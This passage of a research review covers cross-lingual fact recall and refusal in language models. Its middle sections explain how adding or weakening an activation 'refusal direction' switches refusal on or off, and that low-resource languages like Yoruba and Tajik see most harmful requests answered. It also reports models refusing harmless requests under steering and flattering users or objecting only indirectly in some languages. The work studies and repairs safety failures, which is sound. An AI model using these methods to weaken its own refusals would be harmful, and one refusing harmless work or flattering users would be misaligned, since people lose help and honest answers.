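By this count, the last step accounts for only about 22% of errors. The result probably differs from that of Wang and colleagues partly because Lu and colleagues seem to have included questions about facts that the model gets wrong in English too. Lu and colleagues also used a smaller and much less accurate model.

For some of the 616 questions, the model had stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. Lu and colleagues showed this by first recording the model's activations on questions preceded by five worked examples. They averaged these activations over all the languages and kinds of fact, then added the average at an early layer while the model answered new questions without examples. The right English answer then appeared in the middle layers more often. Because such an average can carry very little information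 about any particular fact, the model must already have stored many of the facts behind these additional right answers.

A likely reason for the failed retrieval is that the model didn't fully identify what the question was asking for. When a question asks about a country's main religion, the English word "religion" usually becomes prominent before the answer. At layer 16, the word for the kind of fact was the top token for 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. Bandarkar and colleagues found a similar difficulty with names in unfamiliar scripts, which also began when the model processed the question.

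Lu and colleagues may have overestimated how often retrieval failed, because the logit lens can miss an answer that the model has. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest how large this problem could be. Translating Llama 2's top tokens at layer 30 into the language of the question gave the right answer only 13.9% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for the model's final answers. Translation can't explain the whole drop, because the figure for English was only 43.1%, compared with 81.4% for the final answers. Names that take several tokens are especially hard to read from one layer.

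### Facts that languages don't share

Kang and Kim found that models often answer questions about local facts less accurately in English than in the local language. This should not happen if every question goes through a store of facts that works best in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 78.1% of a set of Korean questions correctly in Korean, but 67.6% after Google Translate had translated them into English. For Chinese questions, the figures were 71.7% and 61.2%. Poor translation may account for some of the loss. Results for Arabic were mixed: Gemini and GPT-4o-mini did better in Arabic, while Llama 3.1 70B and a Mistral model did better in English.

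Right answers in two languages don't prove that the model stores the fact in a shared form either, because it could have learned the fact separately in each. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) tested this by editing facts, as Qi and colleagues had done with Steve Jobs, but on a much larger scale. They chose 500 facts that a model knew in each of 13 languages, changed each answer to a false one in that language, and checked whether the false answer also appeared in the others, as it should if the languages rely on the same stored fact.

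The edits usually did not carry over between languages with different scripts. BLOOM 7B had the best results for such pairs. When it answered correctly in one language, it was also correct in the second 36% of the time on average, but only 8.4% of its edits carried over. In Mistral 7B, the figures for languages that share a script were 54.7% and 37.6%. Many matching answers therefore seem to come from separate copies of the same fact.

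These figures probably understate how much languages share stored facts. An edit may change only one of several ways the model recalls a fact, and it doesn't always carry over to a reworded prompt in the same language. A fact also counted as shared only if the false answer appeared in exactly the right form in the second language, so a model that couldn't write the name in Hindi would seem to have stored the fact separately.

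Storing separate copies of facts for different languages can leave a model with more knowledge than it can use in any one language. Across four 7-billion-parameter models, Ifergan and colleagues found that a model recalled 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, but only 27.6% in its best language and 11.8% in an average one. Sharing all facts across languages could therefore raise accuracy in the best language by about half without adding any new facts.

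Studies that try to make models forget facts suggest that storage of facts is partly shared across languages and partly separate. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a fact in one language often partly removes it in others, even those written in a different script. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), removing the part of a model's parameters shared by several languages caused forgetting in all of them, while removing the remaining part specific to one language mainly affected that language.

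How much of a typical fact is shared across languages remains unclear. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that a model can use different parameters for the same fact when the task changes, which complicates the idea that each fact is stored in one place. It also cites work on OLMo 7B in which a fact's frequency predicted recall better than transfer from other languages did, as the exposure account predicts.

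### Larger models and separate processing

In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) argue that models transfer less between languages when they process each language separately. They gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice tests of reading, general knowledge and common sense. At each layer, they compared the probability of the answer choices in the question's language with that of the same choices in English.

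The smaller models moved towards English in the middle layers. Larger ones stayed closer to the language of the question, and Gemma 2 27B favoured that language from about layer 22. On the reading test, Qwen 2.5 3B transferred fewer correct answers into languages that it processed further from English, with a correlation of −0.5. The correlation was −0.1 for the 7B model and 0.0 for the 32B model, so processing a language separately from English seems to reduce transfer less in larger models. But on the common-sense test, which covered only ten languages, the correlation for the 32B model was still about −0.9.

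These correlations don't show what causes what, because a model may process a language separately when it handles that language poorly. To test for cause, Lim and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's activations for English questions and for the same questions in another language. Adding this difference to the model's activations pushes its processing towards English. This made Gemma 2 2B more accurate, and pushing its processing away from English made it much less accurate. The method helped larger models less, and in some tests it seemed to make Qwen 2.5 32B's answers more consistent with its English answers but less accurate.

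Anthropic's finding that a larger model shares more features does not necessarily contradict this, because the two groups measured different things. Anthropic counted features that became active for the same text in several languages, while Lim and colleagues measured closeness to English words. A large model could share many concepts across languages and still represent them in a form less like English. In Gemma 2 27B, activations for different languages partly aligned between layers 14 and 26. In the smaller 9B version, Yoruba stayed separate from the other languages throughout the model, which would make it hard for the model to use facts from English when answering in Yoruba.

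The best models of late 2026 may behave differently from the ones studied. Except for Claude 3.5 Haiku, these studies examined the activations of open models only, and the detailed counts of factual errors come from models with at most 7 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models, so they can't use these methods to find the layer where an answer goes wrong.

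### A remedy for each failure

If the model has retrieved a fact but can't express it, the remedy should change the last step. Wang and colleagues replaced the final layers with a simple formula, a "shortcut" fitted separately for each language:

- Final activation ≈ *W* × earlier activation + *b*

The researchers estimated the table of numbers *W* and the list *b* from 25 correctly answered examples of each kind of fact. For the question about Canada, the shortcut changed Llama 2's wrong answer to the correct one, the Chinese name for Ottawa. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM.

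But the shortcut also helped in English, where the model doesn't need to switch languages. Llama 2 gained 3.7 points in English and an average of 4.7 points in the other languages. BLOOM gained 11.4 points in English and 7.9 elsewhere. Most of the improvement may therefore come from correcting some other weakness in the last layers. The researchers also tested the shortcut on all the facts in KLAR, including those they had used to fit it.

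Lu and colleagues found better evidence that the last step can be improved. When the right English answer was present in the middle layers, Llama 3.2 3B gave the right final answer only 39.6% of the time. It could translate 56.1% of the answer words when asked to, so it often didn't translate answers that it could have translated. The researchers took its average activations during translation, subtracted its average activations during fact recall, and added the difference at layer 21. This raised the 39.6% to 67.7%. Accuracy improved most in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

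When a model has stored a fact but doesn't retrieve it, the correction is needed earlier in the model's processing. Lu and colleagues combined their translation adjustment with an adjustment derived from worked examples, and accuracy rose by an average of 19 points across the five languages other than English. Putting five examples in the prompt worked better than the adjustment derived from them, but users can't be expected to write examples before every question. Kang and Kim tried a simpler prompt that told models to think in the language where a fact was likely to be documented. On English versions of the Korean questions, this raised Gemini's accuracy from 67.6% to 68.9%, closing about an eighth of the gap.

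None of these methods can supply a fact that the model never learned in any language. For such a fact, the model needs more training text or a document in the prompt, such as the articles that helped Gemini 2.0 Flash on *ECLeKTic*. When the model has learned a fact only in a form tied to Korean, adding English text about it or searching in Korean may help more than improving translation in the last layers.

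Pushing a model towards English can also make local answers worse. Lim and colleagues warn that English-centred methods may reinforce cultural bias in tasks other than reasoning.

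## Measurements inside the model: the signal for refusal

To find out where recall fails, researchers look for a particular answer, such as "Ottawa", in a model's activations. Refusal doesn't depend on a particular answer, so to study it they compare activations on harmful and harmless requests. If the difference between the two is the same in every language, a tendency to refuse learned in English could work in all of them.

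### The refusal direction

Researchers compute the refusal direction from activations recorded at the same layer and token for every request:

- Refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

The result is a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. The arrow's direction shows how the activations differ, and its length shows by how much. Two languages' arrows can point the same way but differ greatly in length.

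In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that this direction strongly affects refusal in English. They tested 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute candidate directions at every layer, then kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing little else. Adding this direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. When asked for three physical health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally gave a list, but with the direction added, it said it couldn't provide the information because yoga could be dangerous.

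Adding the direction changes the model's answers, so the direction is more than a by-product of refusal. The yoga example also shows that adding it can make the model refuse a harmless request.

### The same direction in other languages

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which ignores their lengths:

- Cosine similarity = (each number in one direction times the matching number in the other, all added up) ÷ (length of one × length of the other)

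The score is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random lists of thousands of numbers will almost always score close to 0, so even a moderate score means the directions have something in common.

Wang and colleagues computed refusal directions from the translated requests in PolyRefuse. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, directions from different languages were nearly parallel. They were most similar around layer 12 in Llama and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma, near the middle of each model, where other concepts are also shared between languages. Weakening a direction from any language in which the model reliably refused also weakened refusal in the other languages.

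The researchers then added directions from English, German and Thai while the models answered harmful requests in all 14 languages. With the English direction, Gemma's compliance rate fell to 0% in most languages, but in Yoruba it fell only from 58% (56.6% in the paper's main table) to 28%. The German and Thai directions worked about as well as the English one, and the compliance rate was again higher in Yoruba than in other languages.

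These results show that one direction can control refusal in many languages, but not that it makes a model better at recognising harm. The published rates cover only harmful requests, so a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would also score 0%.

The method may also make the directions look more alike than they are. Before averaging, Wang and colleagues kept only the harmful requests that the model was inclined to refuse, meaning those where typical refusal openings, such as "I" in English or an apology in Japanese, together had a more than 50% chance of starting the answer. In a language where the model rarely refuses, the direction is therefore based on an unusual minority of requests. For Yoruba requests, Llama's typical refusal opening was the English word "I", so the model was probably refusing in English.

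### Why refusal can fail when the direction is shared

Suppose a model's activations consisted of only two numbers. The first gives a request's position along the refusal direction, and the second depends on the language. The model refuses whenever the first number is at least 2.

| Language | Average harmless request | Average harmful request | Difference | Does the model refuse the harmful request? |
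|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | Yes |
| Another language | (0, 5) | (1, 5) | (1, 0) | No |

The difference between harmful and harmless requests is (4, 0) in English and (1, 0) in the other language. These differences point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, but the 1-unit difference in the other language is too small to trigger a refusal.

Adding 1.5 units along the refusal direction would move harmful requests in the other language to 2.5 and harmless ones to 1.5, so the model would refuse only the harmful ones. Adding the full English difference of 4 would push both kinds past 2, and the model would refuse everything. The shift has to be at least 1 and less than 2. The range is much wider in English, where any shift from −2 to just under 2 would still separate harmful requests from harmless ones correctly.

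Aziz and colleagues found something similar in real models. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower along the shared direction. They also added the direction to Qwen2.5 7B in increasing amounts. Refusal rose in every group of languages, but the low-resource group needed a larger amount to reach its highest rate.

Wang and colleagues also found that the activations for harmful requests a model answered lay between those for harmless requests and those for harmful requests it refused. When they shifted these activations towards those for refused requests, compliance fell from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model and language.

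To measure how well each language separates harmful from harmless requests, they used the silhouette score. For a single request, the score compares its average distance from requests of its own kind with its average distance from the other kind:

- Silhouette score = (distance from the other kind − distance from its own kind) ÷ the larger of these two distances

The score for a language is the average over all requests. A score near 1 means that harmful and harmless requests form two tight groups that are far apart, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

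| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest score in all three models, as the explanation predicts. Yoruba has the lowest score in Gemma, which also fits the explanation, but it scores above German in Llama and Qwen. The Llama result is hard to reconcile with the explanation because Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and fewer than 4% in German.

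Wang and colleagues attribute the high Yoruba scores to harmful requests lying unusually close together. This could raise the score even if harmful and harmless requests were also much closer to each other. If a request is on average 3 units from others of its own kind and 4 from the other kind, its score is (4 − 3)/4, or 0.25. If those distances are 0.5 and 1, the score is 0.5, but harmful and harmless requests are less likely to fall on opposite sides of a fixed threshold.

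The silhouette score also depends on the whole activation, so any difference between the two sets of requests can raise it, including a difference in subject matter unrelated to refusal. Position along the refusal direction is more relevant, so the results from Aziz and colleagues support the two-number example better than the silhouette scores do.

Yoruba may be a poor guide to other low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals in Yoruba had little to do with whether a request was harmful. In the other five low-resource languages, the three models refused an average of only 6.5% of harmless requests.

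### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova repeated the experiments in three more languages, using the larger Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows compliance rates before and after she added the English direction.

| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.169 | 24% | 1% |
| Tajik | 0.065 | 92% | 43% |
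| Bashkir | 0.046 | 88% | 41% |

The English direction nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only about halved it in Bashkir and Tajik, so transfer seems to vary in strength between languages. The separation (silhouette) scores follow the same pattern, with English highest at 0.356. Yoruba scored only 0.085 in this model, compared with 0.29 in the smaller Qwen, which is another reason not to rely heavily on a single score.

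The refusal direction computed from Belarusian affected refusal in most of the languages tested, almost as strongly as the English one. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions had little or no effect in any language. The Bashkir results mostly support this. Weakening the Bashkir direction left compliance in English at about 6%, close to the original 5%. Weakening a refusal direction should raise compliance, but in Bashkir it fell from 88% to 72%.

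The conclusion is too strong for Tajik. Weakening the Tajik direction raised compliance with harmful requests from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. Pure noise would be unlikely to do this, so the Tajik direction probably contains some of the shared signal. Its lack of effect in Tajik is weak evidence against this, because the model already complied with 92% of harmful requests in that language, so there were few refusals to remove.

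Ivanova contradicts Wang and colleagues on whether refusal directions are parallel across languages. In Ivanova's tests, only the Belarusian direction closely matched the English one. The Tajik and Yoruba directions differed substantially from the English direction, and the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it at layer 30, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. Yoruba was one of the 14 languages that Wang and colleagues studied, so the disagreement can't be entirely due to Ivanova testing different languages.

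Part of the explanation may be that the signal appears at different depths in different languages. Ivanova used layer 30 for English and Belarusian, but the Bashkir direction matched the English one best around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. A comparison at one layer could miss a signal that is present earlier or later. This also makes the near-zero similarities that Oppong and colleagues found at layer 16 for Twi, Hausa and Amharic harder to interpret, although Swahili reached 0.46 in Llama at the same layer.

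Another possible cause is a shortage of Tajik examples. The method keeps only harmful requests that the model is inclined to refuse, and Qwen refused 8% of the Tajik test requests. If a similar share of the requests used to compute the direction passed this filter, the Tajik average would come from far fewer examples than the English one and would be noisier. Using all harmful requests would avoid this problem, but the resulting direction would reflect how the model represents harm more than how it refuses.

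The differences could also be specific to Qwen2.5 14B, the only model in Ivanova's study. Testing the same languages in Llama and Gemma, at every layer, would help settle the disagreement. For now, the evidence for a shared direction is good for languages in which models usually refuse but weak for those where people most need protection.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Subtracting a model's activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones captures every difference between the two sets. The resulting direction could represent the harm in a request, the model's tendency to refuse it, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell these apart by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last of the formatting tokens, which follow the request and mark where the reply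 should begin.

The model's mistakes, harmful requests that it answered and harmless ones that it refused, were the most informative cases. At the end of the user's request, the model's internal state for a harmful request that it went on to answer resembled its state for other harmful requests. By the end of the formatting tokens, it resembled the state for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The model thus seems to represent harm first and whether to refuse slightly later, and the earlier signal doesn't always lead to a refusal.

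Zhao and colleagues also computed a separate direction at each point. Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show what each one represented. They therefore added a question to the prompt asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction usually left the answer as "No".

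The result for the refusal direction is ambiguous because "No" could be a kind of refusal. A reader raised this point in a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong. The researchers replied that the direction may simply make refusal words more likely, and that they don't know whether models have a deeper concept of declining to answer. The result for the harmfulness direction is stronger evidence, because a direction that only encouraged refusal words would not make the model say "Certainly".

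If the refusal direction mainly favours certain opening words, this supports the wording account's claim that almost any apology is enough. The apology may not even need to be in the user's language, since Llama seems to have refused Yoruba requests in English.

The experiments also support the distinction between recognition and disposition, because the models sometimes recognised that a request was harmful and answered it anyway. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal. In Qwen2, it caught 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%. The signal changed little even after further training made the models accept harmful requests.

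These findings don't show which of the two signals, harmfulness or refusal, languages share. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are close together in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. Wang and colleagues found the strongest similarity between languages around layer 12 of the same model, where the two directions may be hard to distinguish. What they call a shared refusal direction could therefore partly represent harm. Computing both directions in Yoruba and Tajik, at the two points in the prompt, would show whether each one carries over from English.

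### Which step fails in low-resource languages

Aziz and colleagues tried to repair refusal in six low-resource languages. They trained a simple classifier to detect harm from a model's activations, using mainly examples in ten high-resource languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. They strengthened the shared direction when the classifier labelled a request harmful and weakened it when the classifier labelled it harmless.

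On average, the models then refused 67.2% of harmful requests, up from 43.9%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. The few examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 26.6 to 41.5 points with them, but shrank to 19.0 points without them. These results are consistent with the idea that the models represent harm similarly in different languages but the best threshold varies.

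The remaining failures had different causes in different models. The table divides the harmful requests that a model still didn't refuse into those the classifier had detected as harmful and those it had missed.

| Model | Classifier missed the harm | Classifier detected the harm, but the model still didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2% | 67.8% |

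In Amharic, the classifier detected harm in 84% of harmful requests to Qwen, but Qwen failed to refuse 52% of all the harmful requests even with the direction strengthened. A better threshold would help little in these cases. The model may need examples of refusals in Amharic, or a better understanding of the language.

A classifier can detect harmful requests from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that information. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) warns that a direction separating harmful from harmless requests depends on how researchers extract it and may not be the feature the model relies on. In PolyRefuse, the harmful requests also come from safety tests and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so a classifier could learn to tell them apart partly by subject or style.

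Aziz and colleagues also tested the repair on requests from another source, IndoSafety, which covers formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Depending on the model, refusal of harmful requests rose from 6–16% to 60–89%. This makes it less likely that the classifier learned only the quirks of PolyRefuse. The classifier missed about 3% of requests about matters specific to Indonesia, such as separatism or local religious tensions.

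That result is encouraging for local harms. But IndoSafety has no matching harmless requests, so the researchers took harmless examples from PolyRefuse, which contains few sensitive subjects. The classifier might therefore label an innocent question about Indonesian separatism as harmful.

Some evidence suggests that models learn to recognise harm before safety training. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) reports that models without post-training separated harmful from harmless requests at least as well as the chat versions. So far, this result comes only from Qwen models. If it holds for other models, recognising harm in a language would depend largely on pretraining text in that language, while the tendency to refuse would come mostly from post-training in English. Training on more ordinary Tajik text could then make a model refuse more harmful requests in Tajik, even without new safety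 examples.

### One direction or several

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, for example when a question is incomplete or the user asks about the model's childhood. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including crime, hate speech, professional advice and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

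Adding different directions nevertheless had almost the same effect on whether the model refused. The researchers tested each direction on 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. With any of the 11 directions added, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Most of the directions had similar effects in Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model, though the one for incomplete requests had a weaker effect.

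The directions mainly changed how the model refused. The direction from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, while the direction from incomplete requests made it say briefly that it didn't understand. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into features, much as Anthropic did when studying the opposite of "small". They found a small set of features common to many kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds.

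A single direction is therefore a reasonable summary of how to make a model refuse, but too simple a description of what happens inside it. Weakening the direction for safety refusals left roughly 30% to 50% of other kinds of refusal in place, so those kinds must depend partly on something else. Joad and colleagues also cite Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found several independent directions that can each control refusal, and Zhang and Sun (2026), who separated detecting harm from refusing.

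This makes cosine similarities between languages harder to interpret. The similarity of 0.46 between the English and Swahili directions in Llama is within the usual range for two kinds of refusal that have almost the same effect in Gemma, although it is lower than the similarity between the nearly parallel directions of Wang and colleagues. A moderate similarity is therefore compatible with a shared refusal mechanism, but the value of −0.01 for Bashkir gives no sign of one at that layer.

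The choice of requests may also explain some of the similarity between languages, because PolyRefuse has the same mixture of subjects in every language. Requests that people make in Hausa or Korean would have a different mixture, and the directions measured from them might be less alike. The tendency to refuse could still be shared, since *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that refusal directions vary less between categories of harm than harmfulness directions do.

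Some of the refusals that Joad and colleagues studied are close to abstention, such as declining a question that nobody could answer. These refusals shared features with safety refusals but also had their own. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests could therefore carry over to another language better than its tendency to say "I don't know".

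## Real conversations and other dispositions that vary by language

If the exposure account is right, other general tendencies, such as hedging, abstaining or contradicting a user, should carry over between languages about as well as refusal does. The evidence is mixed, and on political questions refusal itself changes with the language.

### Warmth and caution in Claude's conversations

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 real conversations in the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai. The sample was split equally among the models Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It included only subjective tasks, such as advising someone on whether to take a new job.

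Earlier work by Anthropic identified 3,307 values in Claude's answers, and the researchers merged these into 339. Claude then marked which of the 339 were present in each conversation. The researchers reduced the values to four axes by looking at which ones tended to appear together. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

| Axis | Languages at each end | Variation between languages |
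|---|---|---|
| Warmth (encouragement) or rigour (accuracy) | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian | Larger |
| Candour (admitting uncertainty) or execution (a polished result) | Dutch; Indonesian | Larger |
| Deference (accommodating the user) or caution (guarding against risk) | Arabic; English | Smaller |
| Depth or brevity | English; Arabic | Smaller |

Someone who asks in Hindi for feedback on a business plan may therefore get more encouragement than someone who asks in Russian, and come away with a better opinion of the same plan.

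The deference and caution axis is the closest to refusal, so its smaller variation across languages is some evidence that safety-related dispositions are fairly stable. But caution in these conversations mostly meant warning people about risks rather than refusing. Claude was most cautious in English, yet in Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 refused fewer harmless requests in English than in Arabic.

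The four axes capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments. The labels could also be biased, because Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned all of them, as The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports. It might, for example, mistake the ordinary politeness of Hindi for warmth. Anthropic checked the labels by hand and on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but doesn't rule out some remaining bias.

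Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences. Claude's training data may contain too little text in some languages, or too much of one kind, such as professional writing. Anthropic also doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable, since people expect different manners in different languages.

### Recognising a question that has no answer

To abstain well, a model needs some internal sign that it can't answer a question, and it has to decline when that sign is present. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, looked for such a sign in eight languages. They used pairs of questions such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "When did Google release ChatGPT?", where the second contains a false assumption, and trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to distinguish the two kinds.

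A classifier trained on middle-layer activations in one language usually worked in others. For Qwen2.5 7B, a classifier trained on English was 89% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Khmer. Guessing would give 50%. Converting the activations of one language into the form of another closed most of these gaps. The researchers found a similar shared pattern for questions about people and things that don't exist.

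The models' answers reflected much less of this information. The table shows how often two Qwen2.5 models correctly handled the false assumptions, with and without a hint that the question might contain one.

| Language | 7B | 7B with hint | 72B | 72B with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.6% | 41.5% | 58.5% | 72.1% |
| Chinese | 36.1% | 45.6% | 60.5% | 70.8% |
| Vietnamese | 19.7% | 44.2% | 61.9% | 68.0% |
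| Khmer | 8.2% | 11.6% | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Lao | 0.7% | 2.0% | 31.3% | 38.1% |

In Vietnamese, the hint more than doubled the smaller model's score, so many of its failures probably came from a reluctance to object. In Lao, the hint barely helped, which suggests the model couldn't understand the question or write a correction. These figures cover only questions with false assumptions, so they don't show whether the hint also led the models to reject sound questions.

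Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, more directly measured the effect of permission to abstain. They translated 313 maths problems and 1,102 altered versions with no solution into French and Greek. Again, a single classifier trained on all the languages could predict from a model's activations whether a problem was solvable. They then checked how often the classifier's prediction agreed with what the model wrote.

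On the unsolvable problems, the two agreed for Gemma 4 31B only 27% of the time in English, 25% in French and 29% in Greek. When the prompt allowed the model to call a problem unsolvable, agreement rose to 76%, 79% and 79%. That is a gain of about 50 points in each language, whereas the languages differed from one another by at most four points under either prompt.

The smaller Llama 3.1 8B abstained better in English than in French or Greek. Versions of Llama that other developers had adapted to French or Greek abstained more often in that language, including on more of the problems that had a solution. Training in one language can therefore change how often a model abstains in that language without making it better at judging when it should.

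### Whether abstention transfers better than knowledge

In the maths experiment, willingness to abstain carried over between languages slightly better than skill did. Gemma solved 61.3% of the solvable problems in English and 56.5% in Greek, but it flagged unsolvable ones at similar rates in all three languages. However, the Qwen models' ability to object to false assumptions fell sharply in Khmer and Lao, much as refusal of harmful requests does in Yoruba.

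Questions about local facts are a harder test, because a model may be able to answer them in only one language. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) tested abstention in 26 languages besides English. One method it compared translated each question into English, checked whether the model abstained, and applied the result to the original language. If a model could give a Korean singer's birthplace only in Korean, this method would make it abstain needlessly.

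The strongest models do abstain on many such facts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for *ECLeKTic*, whose questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. Across 12 languages, the model was wrong 12.1% of the time and said it was unsure 55.2% of the time. If the remaining 32.7% were correct, the model was right about 73% of the time when it answered. These are averages, so the model could guess more often in some languages than in others.

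Willingness to abstain can also change between versions of a model. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory, and so gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

None of these studies compares recall and abstention on the same local facts in each language. The evidence therefore supports only the limited conclusion that a model's internal signal for unanswerable questions carries over well between languages, but its tendency to decline to answer in response does so only in languages the model handles competently.

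### Confidence without knowledge

A model's confidence can carry over even when its knowledge doesn't. Researchers measure the mismatch by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence:

- Calibration error = the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, with larger groups counting for more

If a model is 80% confident in a group of answers and half of them are right, the gap between its confidence and accuracy for that group is 30 percentage points.

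In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on instruction-following examples in high-resource languages. In one case, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on a general exam in 42 languages rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, but its calibration error rose from 5.1 to 31.7 points. In Yoruba, which the training examples didn't include, confidence increased but accuracy stayed the same.

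The researchers largely fixed this with label smoothing, a training technique that discourages a model from treating any one answer as certain. It cut Gemma's calibration error to 4.4 points, left accuracy almost unchanged, and needed no examples in low-resource languages. The problem was much milder in Llama 3.1 8B, where the error rose from 2.3 to 7.1 points.

In low-resource languages, a model's confidence is also a poorer guide to which of its answers are wrong. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) used a translated exam to measure how often a model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Qwen 2.5 scored 77.6% in high-resource languages and 60.4% in low-resource ones, while Phi scored 63.4% and 50.7%. Chance is 50%, so Phi's confidence would have been almost no help in deciding when to abstain in low-resource languages.

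Users see a model's confidence mainly through its wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o answer 7,494 exam questions in five languages and include an expression of certainty with each answer. When it expressed near certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. Some of this gap reflects the model's overall accuracy, which was about five points lower in Mandarin.

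The model varied far more in how often it sounded certain. It used strong expressions in 42% of its English answers, 53% of its German ones and 80% of its Mandarin ones. In Japanese, 59% of its answers contained a weak expression such as "I think". This roughly matches how speakers of these languages write. The extra hedging may not protect Japanese users, since bilingual participants were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English equivalent.

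Such wide variation in hedging counts against the simplest version of the exposure account. One possible explanation is that a model already learns how people hedge in each language from ordinary text. That text contains few examples of an assistant refusing to help build a bomb, so English safety training would have less to compete with for refusals. No study has tested this explanation.

### Telling users that they are wrong

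*Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) examined how seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, respond to false statements in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student or professor mentioned the statement and asked for something to read about it. Most of the models objected less often in the second case, even to statements they could identify as false when asked, so the problem there is disposition rather than knowledge.

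Across all five languages, the models objected in 65.3% of answers to students and professors. They differed more in how they objected. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most answers that objected did so only indirectly, for example by offering to "correct one small thing". Five of the seven models also gave the most praise in Hindi, which resembles Claude's warmth in that language.

The researchers link the indirectness to cultures where people tend to communicate implicitly. The praise is harder to explain this way, because linguists have described compliments as more restrained in South Asia than in the United States. In the earlier tests with cancer myths, models seemed to correct users more often in Hindi than in English, perhaps only because of how the researchers chose the questions.

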